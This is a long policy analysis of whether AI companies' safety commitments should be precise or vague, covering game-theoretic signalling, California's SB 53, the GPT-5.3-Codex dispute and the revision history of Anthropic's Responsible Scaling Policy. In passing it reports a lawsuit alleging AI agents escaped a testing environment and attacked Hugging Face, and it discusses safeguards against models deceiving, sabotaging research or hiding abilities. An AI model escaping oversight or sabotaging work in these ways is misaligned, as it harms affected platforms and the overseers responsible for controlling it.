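A sincere company would do most of this anyway, so the promise costs it an extra $20 million. An insincere company has three options. It can keep the promise, which costs $150 million because it must build safeguards it doesn't want and delay its launch. It can break the promise and lose $300 million if outsiders notice. The chance that they notice is 80 percent if the wording is exact, which makes the expected loss $240 million, but only 10 percent if the wording is vague, which makes it $30 million. Its third option is to rewrite the promise, at a cost that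 depends on how hard the company has made it to do so.

The table gives the insincere company's costs in millions of dollars, all of them invented.

| Promise | Keep it | Break it | Rewrite it | Worth making for $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, demanding and hard to change | 150 | 240 | 200 | No |
| Vague, but demanding and hard to change | 150 | 30 | 200 | Yes, and then break it |
| Exact and demanding, but easy to change | 150 | 240 | 10 | Yes, and then rewrite it |
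| Exact and hard to change, but undemanding | 5 | 240 | 200 | Yes, and keep it |

Outsiders learn something only from the promise in the top row, because only a sincere company would make it. Both kinds of company would make the other promises. Exact wording is therefore necessary in this example, but it has no effect by itself. It also has diminishing returns. Once the chance of discovery passes one in three, the expected loss from breaking the promise (a third of $300 million) exceeds the $100 million gain. If outsiders already had a 40 percent chance of noticing, more exact wording would not deter any more companies.

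If-then commitments are also a weaker sign of seriousness because the company collects its reward now and pays only if a model reaches the threshold. If it thinks there is an even chance of that, its expected cost of keeping the promise in the top row falls from $150 million to $75 million, and an insincere company will now make that promise too. Promises about distant dangers therefore have a low expected cost, however precisely the company words them. After Anthropic dropped several commitments in 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) how much the company had already benefited from people reacting to those commitments.

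In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can show resolve. It can tie its hands by making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon, or sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops. A published safety promise ties a company's hands. Money already spent on safeguards is a sunk cost, and it remains equally good evidence of seriousness if the company later edits its policy.

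Precise commitments might even suggest that a company is less serious. A sincere company that isn't sure its test is sound may avoid an exact promise because it would feel obliged to keep it, while an insincere company that expects to rewrite the promise has no such worry. Only about a dozen frameworks have been published, too few to tell how often this happens.

### Deciding before the pressure arrives

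Signalling concerns what outsiders can infer about a company. A fixed rule might also change what a sincere company does, because its leaders may judge differently once a finished model is ready for release and a competitor is about to launch.

The classic treatment is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. But people know that a sensible government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build. The government would get a better result if it could bind itself never to build the defences, even though breaking that rule would look sensible every time the question came up. The problem comes from choosing the best action afresh each time, not from dishonesty or stupidity.

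An AI company can have the same problem. Before training, its leaders may sincerely want to withhold any model that fails a safety test. By the time the test result arrives, they have spent the money, the evidence is mixed, and one more exception looks reasonable. If the staff expect an exception, they have less reason to finish the safeguards in time, which makes the exception harder to refuse.

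People also read evidence in their own favour without noticing. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of people the file from a lawsuit over a road accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked them to settle. Of the pairs who knew their roles before reading the file, 28 percent failed to agree, compared with 6 percent of those who learned their roles afterwards. A company that sets a pass mark before it has a model to sell is more like the second group. Anthropic made the same argument for fixed thresholds in May 2024.

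Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker departed from them. This is the original argument for precision. They also wanted institutions that made the rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, and suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years.

Anthropic's policy has never required a minimum wait between publishing a change and putting it into effect. Under v2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company published the new text before it took effect. These steps are useful because they prevent executives from changing the policy alone or in secret. But the company could still publish a new rule one day and launch a model under it the next.

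In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky acknowledged that readers had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy. The phrase comes from the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes held because he had told the crew to ignore any order to untie him. At Anthropic, the officers and board who might want to loosen the policy are also the people who would have to refuse.

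There is a case for less strict commitments. Karnofsky noted that if some developers keep strict promises and others ignore them, the responsible ones may fall behind. The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example had no competitor to fall behind.

Many modern central banks compromise by having an exact inflation target but choosing their own methods. Their governors serve fixed terms, so a government that wants low interest rates before an election can't easily dismiss them. A loose rule is less dangerous if the person applying it gains nothing from a lenient reading, and one reader of Stein-Perlman's post wanted similar independence at Anthropic. The reader asked why the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards, when the board or the trust would have been more independent, and suggested giving the Responsible Scaling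 Officer a single three-year term that nobody could cut short or renew.

A rule with heavy consequences can also distort judgment. Williams and Freund point out that the consequences of reaching a threshold gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. An exact pass mark removes some of that temptation, but a company can still be tempted to skew earlier choices, such as which test to use and how hard to try to bring out the model's abilities.

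### Telling staff what to build

Employees can also use a precise commitment as an instruction. If the policy calls for testing on ten practice networks, an engineer can build ten, and a manager who wants to stop at six has to explain why. A policy that calls only for "appropriate evaluations" sets no target, and the safety team has to argue for its budget again each year.

Anthropic's early hope that its policy would push staff in this way partly came true. Karnofsky called the policy a partial success in stopping people from talking Claude into giving dangerous help, and a mixture of success and failure in information security. By v2.0, Anthropic defined success in both areas mostly by results rather than by lists of safeguards. Staff can measure the first result more easily than the second, which may help explain why his verdicts differ. Testers can attack a model for a week and count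 how often they get through, but a security team has a much harder time finding out whether a skilled thief could steal the model's weights.

An instruction doesn't need to name the method if staff can tell when they have achieved the result. If they can't tell, a list of measures at least gives them something to finish. But the list may contain the wrong measures, and that risk persuaded Stein-Perlman to give up on detailed security promises.

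All this depends on staff believing the instruction will last. Engineers who expect management to soften a requirement before the deadline have little reason to reorganise a year's work around it.

### When the law makes a company keep its word

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) changed this by requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

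The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights. None of the ten requires a number, a named test or a deadline, so the company decides how exact to be and is then legally bound by what it wrote.

Changing the framework remains easy. A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the Act does not define "material", set a standard for the justification or require advance notice. In the invented example above, rewriting an easily changed promise cost $10 million. Even if a public explanation raised that to $60 million, an insincere company would still gain more than it lost.

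The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework or its management of catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Vague wording in a framework makes this exception easier to use, because the company can say it complied under its own plausible reading. But the same section has no good-faith exception to the separate duty to comply with the framework.

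Exact wording also helps employees report violations. The law protects staff who report a violation to the state's attorney general if they have "reasonable cause" to believe it happened. An engineer who knows that the framework required 200 hours of testing and testers stopped after 90 has a much simpler case than one who thinks the testing was not "appropriate".

### The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex

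The new duty led to a public dispute within about six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

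OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It explained in the safety report published with the model that it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, though the company said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

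Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity in the documents. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The loose wording gave OpenAI a defence, but the Midas Project could bring the accusation only because OpenAI had been fairly specific, naming a risk level and attaching safeguards to it. If the framework had promised "suitable safeguards for risky models", there would have been no clear rule to accuse the company of breaking. Partly precise wording may be the most awkward kind to defend. SB 53 permits a company in this position to make the clause clearer, by adding "in conjunction with long-range autonomy", or vaguer, by removing the link between the risk level and the safeguards.

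Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as very low. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, so long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

### Specific claims and sales talk

American law gave companies a reason to prefer vague wording long before SB 53. Courts generally won't punish a business for "puffery", meaning praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it, but they treat specific, measurable claims as statements of fact, which can be false. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a case about advertisements for a slow-growing grass, a federal appeals court ruled that the slogan "Less is More" was puffery but that a competitor could challenge the claim "50% Less Mowing" in court.

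In 2017, the same court applied similar reasoning to a corporate promise. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders had sued after its chief executive resigned over breaches of the company's ethics code. The court ruled against them, partly because such a code is "inherently aspirational" and publishing one is not a claim that everyone obeys it. A lawyer who has read these cases would tell an AI company to write "we aim to test our models thoroughly" and leave out the number of hours of testing.

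Vague assurances can still expose a company to lawsuits, though. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after AI agents running on its experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. It accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experiments, while missing signs for weeks that agents had escaped the testing environment.

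OpenAI can contest these allegations, and its lawyers may call some of the assurances puffery. "Strict" is a matter of opinion, but "constant" is closer to "50% Less Mowing" because a court can ask whether anyone was watching at a particular time. A company that wants to sound reassuring tends to make a checkable claim eventually, even if the claim contains no number.

### Anthropic's separate compliance document

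Anthropic responded to SB 53 by dividing its promises between two documents. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework explains how the company sorts models into capability tiers, protects their weights and responds to incidents. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

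A company has a good reason to keep its voluntary safety policy separate from its legally binding one. If it had to comply legally with every sentence of its only safety document, it would remove the ambitious ones. In a separate voluntary policy, it can set goals that it might miss. The drawback is that readers may think an exact promise in the well-known voluntary policy is legally binding, when the binding document, which few people read, contains a looser version or none at all.

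When Anthropic endorsed the bill that became this law, it welcomed the prospect that developers would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks. It later said that the law ensured developers couldn't abandon these practices "quietly". That is a fair description of the 30-day rule's effect on the compliance framework, since a company can still abandon a practice but must publish a reason. In its proposal for a similar federal law, Anthropic also asks legislators not to lock in particular technical methods.

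SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary policy, because its ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies wherever a developer makes them. If Anthropic claimed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to have a safeguard that didn't exist, the state could object even though the policy is not the compliance document. The state would find it harder to object if the company sincerely announced a plan and later dropped it.

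### Does enforcement encourage exact wording?

Legal force makes an existing exact promise more convincing because breaking it has greater consequences, but it also gives a company still deciding what to write a reason to be less exact. Even honest companies have this incentive, since they can break exact rules by accident. If Anthropic put its old three-month deadline in its compliance framework and again missed it by three days, it would have failed to comply with a document that state law requires it to follow. It could avoid that risk by writing "regularly" instead of setting a deadline.

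In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described some of its plans as public goals rather than commitments. Mowshowitz, in a second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wondered whether it did so to avoid violating SB 53 or RAISE, New York's AI safety law. There is some reason to doubt this, because Anthropic had already moved its main SB 53 duties into a separate compliance framework.

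An exact, demanding clause in a legally enforceable framework is therefore better evidence of seriousness than the same clause was in 2023, because the company accepted a risk it could have avoided with vaguer wording. A vague clause is now weaker evidence of bad faith, because a sincere company with a cautious lawyer might also write one. Legislators who want exact promises from both sincere and insincere companies would have to require them directly, as the European code of practice does for its signatories with measurable risk tiers.

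## Why would early precision lead to later rewrites?

A company can write a good precise commitment only if it knows what it should commit to. Lawmakers have the same problem when they decide how much of a law to settle in advance, which legal scholars usually discuss as a choice between rules and standards.

### When to settle the details

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because drivers know in advance what the law requires, while a ban on driving at an "unreasonable" speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what counted as unreasonable. Louis Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more effort to write, since lawmakers must work out the right answer beforehand. Standards take more effort to use, since drivers have to predict what a court will think and the court has to work out an answer in each case.

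Rules therefore pay off for things that happen often. An exact rule might cost $1 million to research and write, then $5,000 per case to apply, while a standard might cost almost nothing to write but $50,000 per case to apply. The rule would save $45,000 per case and pay for itself by the twenty-third. A busy traffic court might hear 23 cases in a day, but an AI company may find a model crossing a particular danger threshold only once, or never.

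It also makes sense to wait before setting precise limits when a risk is new. Highway officials can study decades of accident records before they choose a speed limit. In 2023, Anthropic had no comparable records, and wrote that there were fundamental disagreements about which threats were realistic and how much extra risk was meaningful. A company that waits until its models are closer to posing a risk will know more about it.

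But a court decides what a standard requires only after the event, which is too late for a catastrophe. No ruling can undo thousands of deaths, and a company that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage probably couldn't pay for it. Somebody has to decide what the standard requires before a company releases a model, and under a voluntary framework the company usually does. It can decide years ahead, when it knows little, or in the weeks before a launch, when it knows more but has a product to sell.

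Kaplow also distinguished the timing of a decision from its level of detail. A rule can be as simple as a single speed limit or as complicated as a table of limits for different vehicles and weather. Anthropic's original pass mark for autonomy was a simple rule. The affirmative case that replaced it in v2.0 is closer to a detailed standard, because the company listed the subjects the case must cover but left open what would make it convincing.

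Simple rules are often wrong in unusual cases. A speed limit of 55 penalises a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road and permits 50 in thick fog. Lawmakers who notice such cases have to amend the text, whereas a court applying a vague standard can decide the next case differently. A company can do the same with a phrase like "significantly help". If it reads the phrase more leniently for its newest model, it has changed its policy without issuing a new version. Counting rewrites therefore makes exact clauses look less stable than vague ones, even if the company's behaviour changes equally under both.

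### The sixfold buffer

The buffer in v1.0 is the best example of an exact promise that Anthropic had to rewrite. The company aimed for its tests to trigger at one sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, and it tested after every fourfold increase.

A model could score just under the trigger, at almost one sixth of the dangerous level. Anthropic would then keep training it and test it again when its effective compute had quadrupled.

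4 × 1/6 = 2/3

This time the model triggers the test when it has reached at most two thirds of the dangerous level. Anthropic wanted a margin so that training could safely continue during testing. If the company's machines took 60 days to bring the model to two thirds of the dangerous level, reaching that level would take another 30 days at the same pace.

The calculation works only if the buffer really is larger than the interval between tests.

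| True size of the buffer | Highest level a model could reach by the next test |
|---|---|
| 6 | 67% of the dangerous level |
| 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 133% |
| 2 | 200% |

Improvements made after training also use up some of the buffer. In v2.0, Anthropic informally estimated that they produced a threefold gain each year, or about 1.3-fold in three months. If that gain were added to the fourfold rise, the model could reach about 88 percent of the dangerous level by the next test. Over six months, the gain would be about 1.7-fold, and the model could reach 115 percent. So a sixfold buffer might have been too small if Anthropic had kept it in v2.0 while extending the time limit to six months.

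The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knew whether any particular test provided a sixfold buffer. To find out, Anthropic would have needed to know how much effective compute a dangerous model would have and how a model with one sixth as much would score on the test. It had no dangerous model to measure, so it had to extrapolate.

Abilities don't rise steadily with computing power, which makes extrapolation unreliable. Suppose a dangerous job has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 70 percent of the time, it finishes the job about 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it finishes about 35 percent of the time. Someone who counted only finished jobs would see almost nothing for a long time, then a sudden jump.

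Even the starting point was uncertain. In May 2024, Anthropic wrote that there was no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to bring out a dangerous ability and training the model to have it. A model's measured ability therefore depends partly on how hard testers try. In v2.0, Anthropic also called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the concept.

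For autonomy, Anthropic chose the 50 percent pass mark partly to create the buffer, but it didn't explain why passing half the tasks would put a model a factor of six below the danger. The rule for overruling a test had the same flaw, because to dismiss a result as too cautious, Anthropic had to conclude that the test's buffer was larger than a factor of six, which it couldn't measure either. Anthropic admitted this in its 2024 compliance review.

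Anthropic would have had to rewrite this clause no matter how sincere the company was. A vaguer promise to leave "a generous margin" might not have needed rewriting, but only because nobody could have shown that Anthropic had broken it.

Anthropic could also have kept an exact rule by testing more often, which it controlled, instead of relying on a buffer it couldn't measure. With a test after every twofold rise, a true buffer of three would have been enough to keep a model at or below two thirds of the dangerous level. Anthropic had suggested twofold testing in v1.0 as a possibility for more dangerous models, but by 2024 the company thought it was already testing too often to test well.

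### Biology tests that settle nothing

With the buffer, Anthropic couldn't tell how far a model was from danger, and in biology it later couldn't tell whether a model had already crossed the threshold. In a footnote to v2.0, Anthropic had predicted that there might be a long period when it couldn't rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

That period had begun by May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026, Anthropic called the period a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company had also supported a long laboratory trial, and described the results as ambiguous.

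Quick tests were more informative when models still did worse than biologists on written questions, as an organiser of a large laboratory trial explained in a post for METR (2026). But by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models could help beginners with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet without AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests turned off.

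Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have made people somewhat less successful, or more than twice as successful. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

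Anthropic's v2.0 threshold was whether a model could "significantly" help people with basic training. Even if the threshold had been more exact, such as doubling their chance of success, this trial couldn't have shown whether the model met it, because a doubling is well inside the trial's range of uncertainty. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

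With a threshold of 15 percentage points, the answer would have been a fairly clear no. A trial needs only about 80 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise that large, close to the number Hong and colleagues had, and the AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks. An exact threshold can therefore resolve some of the ambiguity if the company chooses it with a particular test in mind. The danger is that the company picks a number because it is easy to measure. If many people are trying to build a weapon, a rise below that threshold, such as a doubling from a low rate, could still be disastrous.

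The trial also has limits that better wording couldn't fix. It covered only novices, and METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run. Some participants may not have used the models well, since 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded an image to ask for help. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. A company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it, so it can't wait for a study like this one, which took a team of four more than a year to set up and run.

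Anthropic had similar trouble with AI research. Its AI R&D-4 threshold covered models that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky thinks the problem is more fundamental than measurement. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and the next month he started pushing for the rewrite that became v3.0. When he explained the rewrite in February 2026, he was defending his own work, but he also described pressures inside the company that outsiders couldn't have seen.

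Karnofsky said Anthropic had chosen its targets by asking which safeguards would make the risk low, without first asking whether it could build them. For ASL-3, it needed its models to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give forbidden help, and this proved difficult but possible. At the next levels, staff understood that the company would have to protect its model weights from thieves working for foreign governments. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have it ready in time without pausing for what could be years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

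A badly chosen target does more damage if people take it seriously. Employees who think a requirement is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. Karnofsky called this "goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control.

The requirement also takes time away from work that might reduce risk more. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would struggle to copy the enormous weight files. Karnofsky considered this a reasonable bet, but he worried that the company had neglected many smaller, duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. For ASL-4, he thought staff could either attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements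 and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon.

His most serious complaint was about honesty. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the next biological or AI research threshold, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down, which he thought could be extremely damaging to the company. He also doubted that pausing would do much good while competitors carried on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

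### Precision, severity or poor measurement?

Precise wording only partly explains the later rewrites, because the impossible targets were among the vaguest parts of the policy. Anthropic described its safeguards above ASL-3 as "largely undefined", and staff had to infer that these safeguards would need to keep out foreign governments. The promise was a problem because it demanded so much and was hard to change. More exact wording might have exposed the difficulty sooner.

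Anthropic could also have avoided the problem by defining the higher safeguards in exact terms that were easy to meet. It considered doing this, but decided that it would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Precision is more to blame for later rewrites when people follow only the letter of a rule. Testers who must spend 200 hours attacking a model can fill the time with easy attacks. This is harder to do if they must instead show that a determined criminal's attacks would fail, but then someone has to judge whether they have shown it.

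But vague wording also misdirected people at Anthropic. Karnofsky recalled that employees disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought that even a skilled engineer with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a lower standard that he thought the company probably met even without the limits on outgoing data. A clear sentence about insiders could have settled this early. Anthropic wrote one in May 2025, when it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard in v2.2.

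Any serious priority diverts effort from something else, however precisely it is worded. That diversion becomes harmful when staff learn that another project would reduce risk more but the company can't easily change course. A detailed list that the security team could revise every quarter would cause less trouble than a broad goal that took a year to amend.

The pressure to misjudge a model comes mostly from severe consequences. Suppose a company's limit on a test is 60 points and its new model scores 61. If the only consequence is two more weeks of testing, few people will dispute the score. If the company must stop training for a year, its managers will want to know whether one of the questions was unfair. Replacing "60 points" with "a concerning score" would keep the year-long pause and give the managers more to argue about. Karnofsky felt this pressure after v2.0 had replaced fixed pass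 marks with argued cases.

Anthropic's own decisions fit this explanation. In 2025, it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the biological threshold, so it adopted the ASL-3 safeguards, at what it called a reasonable cost. It also had doubts about the AI research threshold, AI R&D-4. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In both cases, it was practical to act as if the threshold might have been crossed. This wasn't practical at the higher levels, and Anthropic rewrote the policy for those.

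Karnofsky described the goals in Anthropic's new safety roadmap as more specific and realistic than the old requirements. He compared them to a runner's personal best, which is a more motivating target than a world record. He removed the implied promise to delay a model until the company had met them. He believed that most of the old policy's influence had come from everyone at Anthropic knowing that its leaders had publicly backed a goal. If so, his experience is better evidence against rigid and severe commitments than against specific ones.

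### Numbers with a review date

Karnofsky accepts that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but he thinks people underestimate the harm of being bound to the wrong thing. The biology trial shows how such reasoning could happen. An executive who wanted to launch a model could point out that people with AI completed the core tasks slightly less often. A worried colleague could reply that the same people were ahead at almost every step. Both would be accurate, and the phrase "significantly help" doesn't settle which result matters.

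Hong and colleagues limited this kind of argument in their own work by registering their main outcome in advance, so readers would notice if they switched to a more impressive measure afterwards. They also labelled the pooled analysis as a later addition. They could still choose a different outcome for their next trial without being accused of bad faith. A company could likewise fix its thresholds for one round of testing and leave them open to correction before the next.

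For example, a company might write: "A model reaches this threshold if it raises novices' success rate by 15 percentage points. The board will review this number every October, and it remains in force until the board replaces it." Outsiders could then tell a scheduled correction from a change made in the week of a launch. The last clause is important because if the number expired automatically, a company that disliked it could get rid of it by doing nothing.

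Anthropic has used parts of this approach. It called its original autonomy tasks placeholders, but set no date for replacing them. In v2.0, it promised to reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards every year, but did not promise the same for its thresholds. In v2.1, which took effect in March 2025, it promised to reconsider the thresholds whenever it moved to a higher set of safeguards. That is a sensible time to look for new dangers, but it may also be when the company has a powerful new model waiting for release. A fixed date would avoid this overlap, unless the company planned its launches around that date.

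A review also needs new evidence. METR proposed laboratory trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between, and advised companies to consider in advance which results would lead them to strengthen their safeguards. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, but according to the post, a shortage of skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money. The plan also depends on being able to correct a mistake. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a trial goes badly, but published weights can't be taken back, so a company that publishes them would need the result before release.

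## Did the precise parts of Anthropic's policy last less well than the vague parts?

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The first, v1.0, had a pass mark, a sixfold buffer and a three-month testing deadline, and it stayed in force for 392 days, longer than any version since. After the much more flexible v3.0 took effect in February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy four times in 134 days. This is the opposite of what we would expect if exact wording made a policy go out of date sooner.

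This evidence is weaker than it looks. The text of v1.0 lasted partly because staff had stopped following it closely and replaced its autonomy tasks months before anyone changed the document. Most later revisions were also small.

| Version | In force from | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| v2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, split the AI research threshold in two, and dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
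| v2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| v3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Rewrote the policy, ended the pause commitment, and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry |
| v3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold |
| v3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
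| v3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| v3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again and let fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports |

Version 3.4 was still the current policy on November 12, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, wrote about it.

### How long each clause lasted

Individual clauses are more informative than version numbers, because Anthropic often replaced one sentence and left its neighbours alone.

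| Clause | Wording | How long it lasted | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy pass mark of 50% | Exact score, sample tasks | 13 months | Removed it |
| Sixfold safety buffer | Exact, but nobody could measure it | 13 months | Removed it |
| Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Exact deadline, open content | 13 months | Weakened it, then formally dropped it five months later |
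| Insiders that ASL-3 security must stop | Fairly exact | 7 months | Loosened it |
| Two years of AI progress in one | Partly numerical | Since October 2024 | Kept the idea and repeatedly rewrote the definition |
| Help for amateurs with known weapons | Vague ("significantly") | Since October 2024 | Kept the main wording |
| Help for state programmes with new weapons | Vague ("substantially") | Up to 14 months | Replaced it with something more specific |
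| Safeguards above ASL-3 | Largely undefined | 29 months | Turned them into recommendations |
| Board approval of policy changes | Exact | Since September 2023 | Kept it |

The precise clauses seem to have lasted less well than the vague ones. But a single rewrite removed the first three in the table, so they reflect one decision about how to write the policy. Only the buffer had clearly proved unworkable. A different choice of clauses would also change the tally.

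The rule on board approval is precise and has remained through every rewrite. It concerns what Anthropic's own directors do, so no discovery about AI could make it wrong. Anthropic slightly relaxed a related rule, which under v2.0 required it to publish a new version of the policy before that version took effect. Under v3.4, it may publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

The vague threshold for known weapons has also lasted. By v3.4 it had dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and covered only chemical and biological ones, but it still applied to models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. During that time Anthropic's models went from well below the threshold to passing most of the quick tests for it. Anthropic could respond without changing the phrase because "significantly" had never referred to a particular score.

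The threshold for new weapons was also vague, and Anthropic rewrote it anyway. In March 2025 it applied to models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes. By v3.3 Anthropic was describing a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, using a model in place of specialists of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. The resulting weapon had to be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The later wording identifies a shortage of expertise as what currently prevents such attacks. The new threshold may also be harder for a model to reach, because replacing a world-leading specialist is harder than helping one.

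### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has rewritten one threshold more than any other. In v2.0 it covered both models that could do an entry-level researcher's job and a 1,000-fold yearly rise in effective compute. In v2.1 Anthropic split it into two thresholds with separate safeguards. This was sensible, because a model that can replace an entry-level researcher is less alarming than one that doubles the pace of the field.

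The entry-level threshold, AI R&D-4, had no number, and Anthropic struggled to apply it as soon as its models came close. In the technical reports for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the company wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out the threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic published the report on Opus 4.6 and admitted that its judgments about the threshold had become too subjective. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

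In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research as "very low". METR, an outside reviewer that saw some non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating.

By v3.4, the comparable test was whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. That is a far higher bar than doing one junior job, though the cost limit is new and fairly exact. Anthropic moved its concern about sabotage to a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. It still had a rule for sabotage, but no longer had to decide whether a model could do everything a new recruit does.

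### What does it mean to double progress?

Anthropic kept the idea of fitting two years of AI progress into one, but had trouble defining it. In v3.0 it wrote that AI would have to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling how fast AI systems improve or doubling the productivity of the people who improve them.

Researchers' output and the rate of AI progress can rise by very different amounts. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, so that doubling either one alone multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.4. If AI tools doubled every researcher's output, Anthropic would have reached the threshold as measured by output but been well short of it as measured by the rate of progress. In v3.1, five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic said it meant the rate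 at which AI systems improve.

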